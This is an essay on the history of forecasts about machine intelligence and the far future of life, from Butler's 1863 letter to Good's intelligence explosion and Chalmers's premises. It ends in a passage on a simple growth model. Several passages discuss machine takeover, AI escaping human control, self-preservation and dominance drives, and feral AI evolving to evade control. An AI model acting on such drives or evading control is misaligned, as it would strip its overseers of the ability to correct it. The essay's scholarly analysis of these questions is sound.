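# How scientists have forecast machine intelligence and the future of intelligent life

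## What scientists have tried to forecast, and what a forecast can rest on

Long-run forecasts of intelligence are claims about what thinking machines and intelligent life will become, over spans from a few decades to trillions of years. They go back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would in time take humanity's place. Biologists, physicists, statisticians, computer scientists and economists have since made forecasts too, but they have never formed one discipline and they rely on different kinds of evidence. A roboticist might extrapolate the speed of computers, for example, while an astrophysicist works out when the last stars will go dark.

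### Three separate questions

Three questions recur in this writing: when machines will match human minds, what will happen to people after that, and how long intelligence can last and how far it can spread in the universe. Authors often treat these as one question, although answering one does little to answer the others. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether life could survive indefinitely in an expanding universe. He thought it conceivable that within another ten billion years life would move from flesh and blood into something like an interstellar dust cloud or a sentient computer. Someone who expects thinking machines this century and someone who expects them in a billion years can both accept his argument, because it doesn't depend on the date. Nor would knowing the date be enough to predict what happens to people. They might prosper alongside the machines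 or be replaced by them, which some authors call succession. The dangers include existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The difficulty of a forecast depends on its subject as well as on how far ahead it looks. In some respects we know more about the far future of matter than about the next few centuries of civilisation. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of the traces that Earth's future technology might show to a distant astronomer, derives its scenarios from human needs and stops at 1,000 years. To reach 10,000 years, the method would have to include geological change and the evolution of the biosphere, and at a million years human needs may no longer be a guide. Dyson, by contrast, could use fairly simple physics to estimate that the longest-lived small stars will cool in about 10¹⁴ years (a hundred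 trillion).

### What a mind is made of

Most authors use "human-level machine intelligence" to mean a machine that can do the mental work people do about as well as they do, but they set different thresholds. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. Some surveys of AI researchers ask instead about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could pass Turing's test years before it met the survey definition, so two forecasters may name different years only because they use different definitions. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. These definitions concern only performance, so a machine could meet them whether or not it was conscious.

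Substrate independence is the assumption that a mind depends on its structure and not on the material it is made of. Dyson asked whether a copy of his brain with the same structure but made of different materials would think it was him. If it would not, because consciousness depends on the particular matter, then life can never leave flesh and blood. It will always need warmth, liquid water and free energy (energy available to do work), and it must end because a galaxy holds only a finite supply of free energy. If structure is enough, life can take whatever form suits a colder universe, and one can begin to calculate its future. Dyson adopted the working hypothesis that structure is enough because, he said, he was a philosophical optimist.

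Nearly all forecasts of machine intelligence, and most forecasts of intelligent life, depend on some version of this assumption. Predicting that machines will match human minds requires a modest version, that the relevant abilities do not depend on living tissue. Predicting that people will survive as machines, or that a civilisation of machines would carry on conscious life, also requires that experience can carry over to machines. Whenever a machine does mental work that used to take a person, the modest version gains support. This is much weaker support for the stronger version, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences.

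Scientists who disagree about the future of life often share the assumption that consciousness has a physical, computational basis. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman disputed Dyson's view that life could be eternal, but they made the same assumption about consciousness. The only forecasts that don't need this assumption are those that leave minds out altogether, such as calculations of when stars burn out and some statistical arguments based on how long humanity has lasted so far.

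### Possible, conditional and dated claims

A forecast can be a claim that something is physically possible, that it will happen if some condition holds, or that it will happen by a certain date. These claims can be wrong in different ways, and much confusion comes from testing one kind as if it were another.

A claim that something is possible fails if the physics behind it turns out to be wrong or incomplete. Dyson calculated that a society could live for ever on a finite store of energy by cooling down and hibernating. This claim did not depend on whether any civilisation would choose to hibernate. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as if driven by a cosmological constant, which is a constant energy of empty space. Krauss and Starkman showed that such a universe has a minimum temperature, below which life would have to use energy for refrigeration,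 and that this rules out an endless future.

Claims that something is impossible are also forecasts, and they can rule out less than they seem to. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) discuss Bruce Edmonds's proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. They point out that the proof still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it does not rule out advanced AI.

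The proposal for the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, which gave artificial intelligence its name, contained a conditional claim. The organisers thought that if a carefully selected group of scientists worked together for one summer, they could make a significant advance on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement in machines. The claim failed because the condition was more or less met but the advance did not follow, as the problems proved far harder than the organisers had supposed. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless judge that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, because its organisers had hands-on experience of what computers could do and had broken the problem into parts. A conditional claim can also go untested for decades. The economist Robin Hanson argued that human-level AI would put ordinary people out of work en masse if it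 were cheap to run and easy to copy, and nobody can check that until such a system exists.

A forecast that gives a date is wrong if the date passes without the event, but the event may still happen later. Turing estimated that by about 2000 machines would fool a questioner some 30 per cent of the time. None did so by then, but language models did in the 2020s. A critic who in 2001 took the missed date as proof that machines could never do it would have made a worse error than Turing's.

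Many dated forecasts depend on all three kinds of claim. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does and used the trend in hardware to estimate when machines would match it. This gives a date for human-level intelligence only if silicon can do a brain's work and ability follows once the hardware exists. Armstrong and colleagues questioned the link between hardware and ability. We may be able to use Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when the hardware will arrive, but we still have to take the forecaster's word that it will be enough.

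### How the far future became a subject for astrophysics

Physical eschatology is the branch of astrophysics in which scientists calculate the far future of stars, the universe and life in it. The word "eschatology" once referred only to theological doctrines about death, judgement and the end of the world. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography of 202 items, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2002) traces the modern field back to essays of the 1920s by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal. The essays were speculation, but they inspired later physicists, including Dyson. Serious calculation started in 1969, when Martin Rees published a study of how a collapsing universe would end, with the word "eschatological" in its title.

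Ten years later, Dyson searched the literature on the far future of the universe and found only a handful of papers, still written in an "apologetic or jocular style". He contrasted this with the study of the early universe, which had been disreputable thirty years before but no longer was. He noted that Steven Weinberg's well-known book on the first three minutes of the universe had 150 pages about those minutes and five about the whole of the future. Dyson published his own paper, which had equations throughout, in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, and said he hoped to make the end of the universe a respectable subject.

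Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin's *A Dying Universe* (1997) gave physical eschatology its name and its most comprehensive survey. It traces the future of stars, galaxies and black holes out to about 10¹⁰⁰ years, using "cosmological decades", each ten times as long as the one before. By 2002, Ćirković could list two conferences and papers in the leading physics and astronomy journals, but the field had no journal of its own. Acceptance was still patchy, and an anonymous referee had asked "What in the world is physical eschatology?" when rejecting one of Ćirković's manuscripts the year before.

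Ćirković argues that physicists have no obvious reason to study only the past, since the laws of physics, with minor exceptions, do not distinguish it from the future. Adams and Laughlin deliberately left life out of their forecast, but Dyson had insisted that nobody can calculate the long-range future in detail without it, because intelligent beings may rearrange matter on a large scale. Ćirković sides with Dyson but concedes that the physics is better established than the biology, since physicists have tested their laws thoroughly while biologists are still arguing over the definition of life. In a companion paper, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he adds that most work on the future of intelligence also has to assume what civilisations will want.

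All of this work assumes that the relevant laws are already known. Ćirković, following the philosopher Karl Popper, sees a difficulty in this. Even a perfect calculator that had the true laws of physics would also have to know that its knowledge of them was accurate and complete, and no observation could ever establish that.

Dyson assumed that the laws of physics do not change with time and that we already know the relevant ones. He had evidence for the first assumption. About two billion years ago, a natural nuclear reactor ran in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon, and it left behind samarium isotopes whose proportions are very sensitive to the strengths of the nuclear and electrical forces. Those proportions imply that the forces have not drifted by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ per year. That is an impressive record, but two billion years is a very short baseline for extrapolating to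 10¹⁰⁰ years. Dyson admitted that he could offer no experimental evidence for the second assumption, even in principle. Adams and Laughlin called the constancy of the laws an "article of faith" and expected later physics to revise their results.

Revisions have come quickly. Dyson treated the proton as perfectly stable, for simplicity, but before his lectures reached print other physicists had published a spate of theories in which it decays. Adams and Laughlin assumed that it does decay, which changes the fate of every dead star. Astronomers then found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and now even the cosmological constant is in some doubt. In March 2025 a collaboration mapping the expansion over the past 11 billion years reported hints that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, may change over time (Berkeley Lab, *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That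 Dark Energy May Evolve*, 2025). The evidence reached at most 4.2 sigma (Smithsonian Magazine, *Mysterious Dark Energy Might Be Weakening*), short of the five that physicists require for a discovery, and the Cambridge astrophysicist George Efstathiou did not find it decisive. Constant dark energy would keep separating every particle from every other until all activity stopped, but if dark energy does change, other endings are possible (Quanta Magazine, *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker*, 2025).

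### Kinds of evidence, and what would count against each

Physical law is only one of the foundations on which forecasters have built.

| Forecaster | Year | Profession | Main question | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler | 1863 | Writer | What will happen to people | Analogy with evolution |
| J. B. S. Haldane | 1927 | Biologist | How long humanity can last, and as what | Evolutionary biology |
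| J. D. Bernal | 1929 | Physicist | What people will turn themselves into | Evolution continued by design |
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Mathematician | When machines will pass for people | Expert judgement |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Statistician | What follows once machines outthink people | Reasoning about self-improving machines |
| Martin Rees | 1969 | Astrophysicist | How a collapsing universe would end | Physical law |
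| Dyson | 1979 | Physicist | How long life can last | Physical law |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Roboticist | When machines will match human minds | Trends in computing power |
| J. Richard Gott | 1993 | Astrophysicist | How long humanity will last | Our place in time |
| Robin Hanson | 1998 | Economist | Whether civilisations survive and spread | The silent sky |

An analogy with evolution is weaker where machines differ from organisms in relevant ways, for instance if they vary and compete only as far as people arrange it. Good's argument starts from the premise that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The argument would be weaker if each round of improvement took more effort than it gave back.

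Trends are hard to test because a trend doesn't explain what causes it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still hold. Moore's law does well on this test, since it is hard to imagine a technological market economy in which it broke down. Hanson's forecast of a coming revolution, based on the spacing of earlier ones such as farming and industry, does worse because industry might have come much later without Europe's coal. A forecast can also fail even when the trend continues, since hardware can improve as predicted without producing the expected ability.

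The silent sky is the absence of any sign of other civilisations in a galaxy old enough to have produced many. A single confirmed detection would upset most of what people have inferred from it. Without one, critics can still question the motives that the argument ascribes to other civilisations, but an explanation based on motives has to cover all of them, since one expansionist civilisation would be enough to leave visible signs. Telescopes cannot test Gott's argument, which treats the present as a random moment in humanity's whole span. Very long survival would count against a forecast of early extinction, but that evidence would take a very long time to arrive, so the dispute is mostly about whether we may treat our position as random.

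Armstrong and colleagues report that expert judgement works best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and forecasting AI offers neither. They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and everyone else. They suggest this is partly because some goals need only steady work, which managers can schedule, while others need a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a computer-checked proof, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Armstrong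 and colleagues had chosen the problem to show how wide the error bars on a date for AI should be. Wide error bars include early dates as well as late ones, so a goal may be close even if nobody can date it.

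## Forecasts from biological evolution, from Samuel Butler to J. D. Bernal

The earliest forecasts of machine intelligence contained few dates. They grew out of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) and rested on three premises. The first is that mind is a product of evolution, so there is no reason to think that the human mind is the last or the best of its kind. The second is that human designs change faster than inherited traits. The third is that the better adapted displace the rest. If all three are true, the next leading form of intelligence will be designed, either a machine or a human being rebuilt as one.

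The people who made this argument rarely set it out so neatly, and they disagreed about where it led. Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would rule, but by 1865 he was arguing the opposite. The biologist Haldane expected people to remake themselves by breeding, while the physicist Bernal expected them to use surgery.

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler read Darwin soon after he moved to New Zealand in 1859. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines", now in the collection *Canterbury Pieces*, appeared in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. He traced all machinery back to the lever, as a naturalist traces animals back to a common ancestor. Comparing the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, he argued that machines had developed much faster than animals and plants.

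Butler wrote that among machines, usefulness to man takes the place of natural selection. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, and the rest die out. He thought some machines even had rudimentary organs, useless parts that showed their descent from an older type. One of his examples of machine evolution was the watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

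Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. They would probably live well, because machines would depend on them for feeding, repairs and help with reproduction, at least until machines had reproductive organs of their own. Butler still called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he said, the objection proved that human servitude had already begun.

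It is hard to tell how far Butler was joking. In July 1865 the same newspaper printed his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken meditation"), in which he called it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent", in fact Butler himself, who had treated machines as living rivals. He now described machines as extra limbs. He argued that the first monkey to carry a stick had added something to its body, and that a railway train was the same kind of addition. On this view, humans grow by inventing machines, so there is no second species to take over.

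Butler tried to combine both ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) that he now had people and machines evolving together, with the market driving the process and the machines living as parasites on the human taste for material comfort. He also answered the objection that no machine gives birth to a copy of itself. Some plants cannot reproduce without bees, he argued, and only some ants in a colony breed, but nobody denies that plants and ants reproduce.

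### Machines that reproduce

In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, the artificial life researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin (2020) sort self-replicating machines into three kinds by what they can do. A "standard-replicator" builds a faithful copy of itself. An "evo-replicator" builds copies with slight, heritable variations, so they can evolve by natural selection. A "maker-replicator" produces useful goods as well as copies of itself. Philosophers were discussing standard-replicators by the late 1600s, when they argued over René Descartes's view of animals as machines. The idea of evo-replicators appeared within ten years of Darwin's book, and the idea of maker-replicators in the 1940s and 1950s.

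Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, gave the clearest early account of an evo-replicator in a talk to a Cambridge debating society in about 1867. His machine had a brain of wheels joined by bands. A band tightened whenever its two wheels turned at the same moment, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. The machine might also make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. Marshall said natural selection would then be in full operation. Unlike Butler's machines, which were selected by human buyers and users, Marshall's needed nobody to choose between them. His paper had almost no influence because it was not published until 1994.

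Novelists and playwrights took the idea much further.

| Work | Year | How the machines keep themselves going | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot, "Shadows of the Coming Race" | 1879 | They reproduce and evolve by natural selection | They lose their work, then decline in mind and body |
| E. M. Forster, *The Machine Stops* | 1909 | One worldwide machine repairs itself | They grow feeble, and their world collapses when the repairs fail |
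| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* | 1920 | Robots build robots from a secret formula | The robots rise against them |
| S. Fowler Wright, *Automata* | 1929 | Machines design their own offspring | Machines take their place |
| John W. Campbell, *The Last Evolution* | 1932 | Machines design ever better machines | They live peacefully with the machines until invaders from space wipe them out |

In their 2018 paper, Taylor and Dorin group such works by the outcome they describe: machines take over, human evolution changes course, or society reorganises around machines that meet every need. Most of the writers thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable. Only Čapek gave much attention to whether people could control how the machines reproduce. In his play, the humans' last bargaining chip is the written formula without which the robots will die out. These works of fiction show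 that people imagined and feared a machine takeover before the computer existed, but they are not evidence that one is likely.

### Haldane: evolution under human direction

Haldane thought Butler's prediction horrible. Near the start of *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), which he first read to a Cambridge society in February 1923, he wondered whether a new star might be a world that its inhabitants had blown up, and then mentioned the prediction. He said little more about machines as successors because he believed that the centre of scientific interest had moved from physics and chemistry to biology. He expected the deepest changes to be to living things, including people.

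Haldane made the point through a mock essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future. The student reports that in 1951 two scientists produced the first ectogenetic child, one that develops outside the body from egg to birth. France was producing 60,000 a year by 1968, and in the student's own time fewer than 30 per cent of British children are born of a woman. Ectogenesis affects evolution because a small, selected group of men and women become the parents of the whole next generation. The student claims startling progress, including more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. Haldane himself added that voters might one day choose their descendants' traits at elections.

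In Haldane's forecast, selective breeding by people would take the place of natural selection. He assumed that musical talent and honesty were strongly inherited, without which breeding could not improve them so quickly, but he offered no evidence for this. He also acknowledged that people might not survive their new powers.

In "The Last Judgment" (1927), J. B. S. Haldane looked about forty million years ahead, in the form of a lesson broadcast to infants on Venus. He chose that span because our ancestors forty million years ago were already mammals, probably recognisable as monkeys, and he felt able to imagine an equal change in our descendants. Four hundred million years ago our ancestors were primitive fish, and he could not picture a change that large.

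In the story, people destroy the Earth by running their civilisation on tidal power, which slows the planet's rotation. The day would naturally take 50 billion years to become as long as the month, but tidal engines cut this to less than 18 million. The moon then moves back towards the Earth until it breaks up and buries much of the surface under molten rock.

In Haldane's story, most of humanity sees this coming and does nothing effective about it. By the year five million, people live for three thousand years and are happy. They have stopped evolving because they have abolished natural selection and like the human form as it is. A few hundred thousand decide to breed themselves for Venus. After ten thousand years their descendants can live on a tenth of the Earth's oxygen, though tolerance of the heat takes far longer. Of the 1,734 large ships that set out, 11 land safely. The colonists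 become parts of a "super-organism", with no capacity for pity and a radio sense through which they always hear the voice of the community. Nearly everyone else stays on Earth and dies, although a newspaper report of Haldane's time, headed *From Earth to Venus*, said that most of the human race would leave in a hurry.

Haldane vouched for the tidal calculations in his story but did not claim that its events would happen. He wanted to illustrate two rules for forecasters, that the future will not be as we would wish it and that we must use a proper timescale. The story also departs from the usual evolutionary argument, because the old humanity dies in a disaster of its own making, after millions of years without wanting to change, rather than being displaced by a better-adapted rival.

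### Bernal's world, flesh and devil

Bernal tried to forecast more methodically in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). His title refers to three struggles: with the forces of nature, with the body, and with human desires and fears. He considered progress in each one separately, assuming that people otherwise stayed the same, and then combined the results. He left out discoveries nobody had yet imagined, though he admitted that one of them might change the whole course of events. He also thought that we can predict fairly well how a field will develop but not how fast, which helps explain why he gave so few dates.

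Bernal was most confident about the physical world. He wrote that rockets would carry people off the Earth, and that ships might then travel on huge metal sails pushed by sunlight. Permanent homes in space would follow. He designed a hollow globe about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids or similar debris, in which twenty or thirty thousand people would float without gravity. It would get its energy from sunlight, like an enormous plant cell, and recycle all its waste. Each globe would reproduce by building another alongside itself. As the globes multiplied, competition would return to evolution, between whole settlements instead of individuals. They would compete for sunlight and raw material until some colony set out for another star, on a voyage of hundreds or thousands of years.

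Bodies made for the Earth would be a nuisance in such places. Bernal considered Haldane's method of altering heredity but judged it too slow and limited by what flesh and blood can do. He thought surgery was more direct. He imagined a life in stages, like an insect's. A person would first spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, free for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short rigid cylinder, where fluid would cushion it and an artificial heart, lungs and gut would supply its blood. Electrical connections would join its nerves to telescopes, microphones, chemical sensors and mechanical limbs, some of them far away. He called the account a fable, but thought it might begin with an eminent physiologist who broke his neck and had to give up his body or die.

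Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect it to another brain, by wire or radio. Brains that stayed connected would grow into a compound mind. A single brain might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, but a compound mind could replace its members as they died and keep their memories, so it would be immortal barring catastrophe. Bernal then supposed that synthetic parts could replace the brain cells themselves without interrupting consciousness. This is the stronger version of substrate independence, and he asserted it without argument. Beyond that, he could foresee only a humanity of scattered atoms that communicate by radiation and perhaps turn entirely into light.

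### An even chance, and a divided humanity

Bernal gave this scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of happening. Few forecasters of his time offered odds. But he did not calculate the figure or attach a date to it, and "something like it" covers so many outcomes that hardly any event could prove him wrong. The figure is best read as a sign that he meant the scheme seriously.

Bernal did not expect everybody to take part. He pointed out that evolution seldom moves every creature from one way of living to another, and that more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it. Past aristocracies had failed to become separate kinds of human because they differed only superficially from everyone else, who soon caught up. Scientists might succeed, since they could alter their own bodies. Bernal pictured technicians and experts, about ten per cent of the world's population, running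 the world as an efficient machine for providing food and comfort, and using psychology to keep the other ninety per cent docile and apparently free. The majority would notice that something terrifying had happened only when it was too late to stop it.

He saw more than one way for this to end. If there were not room for both types, the better organised would have to reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience, which he presented as self-defence. If the altered people had already moved into space, they could leave the Earth to the rest and manage it as a "human zoo", so skilfully that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed and experimented on. His odds leave open whether an outcome like that would count as progress.

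Bernal listed many obstacles. Specialisation might leave scientists ignorant of one another's work, and the problems of nature might outgrow the supply of people able to solve them. He was more worried that people would lose the desire to go on. If psychology could satisfy ordinary human wants completely, the human race might settle into a contented life of eating, dancing and love-making. A crisis in industrial society might also release the hatred that mechanisation had already aroused. Bernal admitted that the bodily changes disgusted him too.

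Bernal saw two obstacles to the split. Science draws labour and talent from the whole of society, so it cannot easily cut itself off. Scientists also resemble their neighbours in everything except their work, and the idea of abandoning most of mankind would shock them. He thought both obstacles would weaken with time, especially in a communist state where scientific institutions gradually became the government. He could not say what a new body would do to the mind inside it, and he warned that the effects might wreck the whole organism. He also warned that greater wisdom would not make the future safer, because people who know more will take greater risks.

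### Do machines evolve?

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Machines loosely satisfy these conditions. Designs differ, new models copy most features of old ones, and some designs sell while others disappear. But engineers make most of the changes on purpose, and they can copy a useful part from an unrelated machine, whereas animals hardly ever acquire traits from unrelated species. This is one reason designed things change so quickly. Deliberate design also makes the process less like evolution in the wild and more like cattle breeding, in which breeders can select for obedience.

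The same argument has revived over AI. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks holds that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire drives to preserve themselves, dominate and gather resources. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They argue that people are domesticating AI, because companies, customers and regulators all favour helpful, compliant systems. They think selfish machines would be likely only if AI went "feral" and reproduced without supervision.

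Maarten Boudry has since answered a critique by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). By his account, they find the comparison with domestication misleading because farmers breed animals for traits such as milk, which have nothing to do with control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which lets humans control animals. They add that anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose files are public. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The chess example is weak evidence, since a chess program can only choose moves.

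In the computer experiment Tierra, digital organisms copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved although nobody had selected for them. Natural selection therefore works in computers as well as in living tissue, a point Boudry also makes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is closer to practical AI. It picks a coding program from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Because people chose the tests, Boudry classes it as selective breeding rather than natural selection. He still thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release AI systems that reproduce unsupervised, by accident or from malice, and that efforts to eradicate them would favour the strains best at evading control.

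So Butler's conclusion does not follow from selection for usefulness alone. But he also had another argument for it, which does not require machines to be selfish. Each owner gains by making a machine a little more capable, and after enough of these improvements people can no longer manage without machines or switch them off. Domestication does not prevent this, because people would come to depend most on the most obedient and useful machines.

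### Does the new form replace the old?

Bernal's example of fish is a good objection to the premise that the better adapted displace the rest. Animals that left the sea did not displace fish, because they lived elsewhere and ate different food. A new form drives out an old one only if both need the same things. Butler's own example supports the objection on a small scale, since watches became smaller and cheaper, as he expected, but people still use clocks.

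The record is less comforting where two forms compete. Boudry observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey, but he concedes that humans are an exception, because they drove several species of large mammal to extinction. These extinctions seem the closest precedent for the arrival of a more intelligent competitor, although Boudry adds that feral AI would also have to contend with tame AI on the human side. The mammals had no such ally.

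Usefulness is not much protection either. Butler expected that machines would need people, as people needed horses, and would therefore treat them kindly. Within a century of his letter, tractors and motor vehicles had taken over most of the horse's work, and the number of horses in Britain and America had fallen steeply. The numbers fell because people stopped paying to breed and feed so many horses, not because they had turned against them.

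### The time these forecasts allowed

The premise that designed things change faster than inherited ones has held up best. Human bodies are almost the same as in 1863, while machines have gone from steam engines to programs that write and reason. Butler expected this to happen over "the course of ages". Haldane often allowed too much time as well. In *Daedalus* he guessed that wind might solve England's power problem in four hundred years, and after one hundred it was supplying more than a quarter of Britain's electricity. In "The Last Judgment" nobody returns alive from the moon in the first eight million years, but astronauts did in 1969, 42 years after he wrote it. He expected changes in reproduction too soon. He dated ectogenesis, the growth of a baby outside the womb, to 1951, but the first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978, and she grew in her mother's womb.

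Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and the first spacecraft to send data from its surface was an uncrewed Soviet probe in 1970. This fits Bernal's view that machines are better suited to space than human bodies are. However, the globes he imagined as space habitats are still far off, and so is his idea of a brain kept alive in a cylinder. Surgeons have connected electrodes to the brains of paralysed people, without removing the brain from the body, so that they can move a cursor or a robotic arm.

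Bernal's main error was about the order of events. He assumed that machines would come to think by gradually replacing the cells of living brains with synthetic parts. Engineers instead built machines that did mental work from the start, using the electronic computer, the sort of unimagined discovery he had chosen to leave out. Marshall's wheels and bands, which learned by association, were a better guess at the method. Taylor and Dorin noted in 2018 that nobody had yet built the large self-reproducing machines of the early stories, and that they knew of no serious research on machines that design themselves. By 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine was rewriting its own code. A program can now copy itself in seconds, but it still needs chips and power stations that people build and maintain, so the dependence on people that reassured Butler has not quite ended.

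## Forecasts from machines that improve themselves

In Butler's account, machines improved because people kept the better ones and scrapped the rest. If machines could also design their successors, progress would no longer depend on how fast people think, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last. This feedback is known as an intelligence explosion. The argument for it does not rely on an analogy with natural selection. Campbell had used the idea in his 1932 story, but scientists took it up only once electronic computers existed.

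### The first statements

Turing came close to forecasting self-improving machines in 1951, in his talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" to a Manchester discussion group. Once machines had begun to think, he said, it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. He did not say that they would design their own successors.

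The word "singularity" entered the subject through a secondhand account of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer. In a 1958 memorial article, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled them discussing the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, for example because it has grown to infinity. Ulam's recollection is one sentence long and concerns technology in general, so it is weak evidence that von Neumann expected thinking machines to cause the change.

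Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more worried about what people would ask machines to do. In *Science* in 1960, he discussed Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener argued that a machine can escape our control by acting faster than we can follow. If we cannot step in once it has started, we had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces nothing that people have not put into it. This hardly answers Wiener, because the danger he described comes from a machine that pursues exactly the purpose it was given.

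In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

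Good's condition that the machine be docile is strange, because people would have to rely on the machine's good behaviour to learn how to ensure that it behaves well. He gave no reason to expect docility. His definition is also stricter than his argument requires, because a machine that was poor at poetry and politics could still start the process of self-improvement if it was good enough at designing machines.

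The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a narrower range of dates in "The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might take the form of a single computer, a large network, or people who were closely linked to computers or biologically enhanced. He compared the event to the rise of humans, who solve problems much faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in computer hardware. The feedback argument does not give a date, since the feedback begins only when a machine is good enough to start it. Good had forecast an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but none was built.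 Vinge's range has four years left.

### The argument in premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument so that readers could accept or reject each step:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
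3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant disasters, deliberate prevention or a lack of interest in continuing. He also allowed much more time than Vinge did, with centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

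Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, and that people might copy a brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as a program they can refine or run on better hardware, a somewhat better machine should follow. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can easily extend that method.

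The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which relies on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations. How long that takes depends on the time each generation needs. If every generation takes the same time, intelligence grows at a constant percentage rate. If each takes less time than the last, the rate increases.

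### A simple model of the feedback

The simplest way to put this in mathematical terms is to let I stand for the machines' ability and assume that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^k

The constant c sets the initial pace of growth, and k measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If k were zero, better machines would not help make further improvements, and ability would rise by the same amount every year. Every row of the table starts at I = 1 with c = 0.1, so ability initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

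| k | I after 5 years | I after 9 years | I after 50 years | Time for ability to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 12 | Lengthens: 8.3 years, then 11.7, then 16.6 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 | Stays at 6.9 years |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 1,024 | Shortens by about 7 per cent each time; I is infinite at year 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Already infinite | Halves each time: 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25; I is infinite at year 10 |

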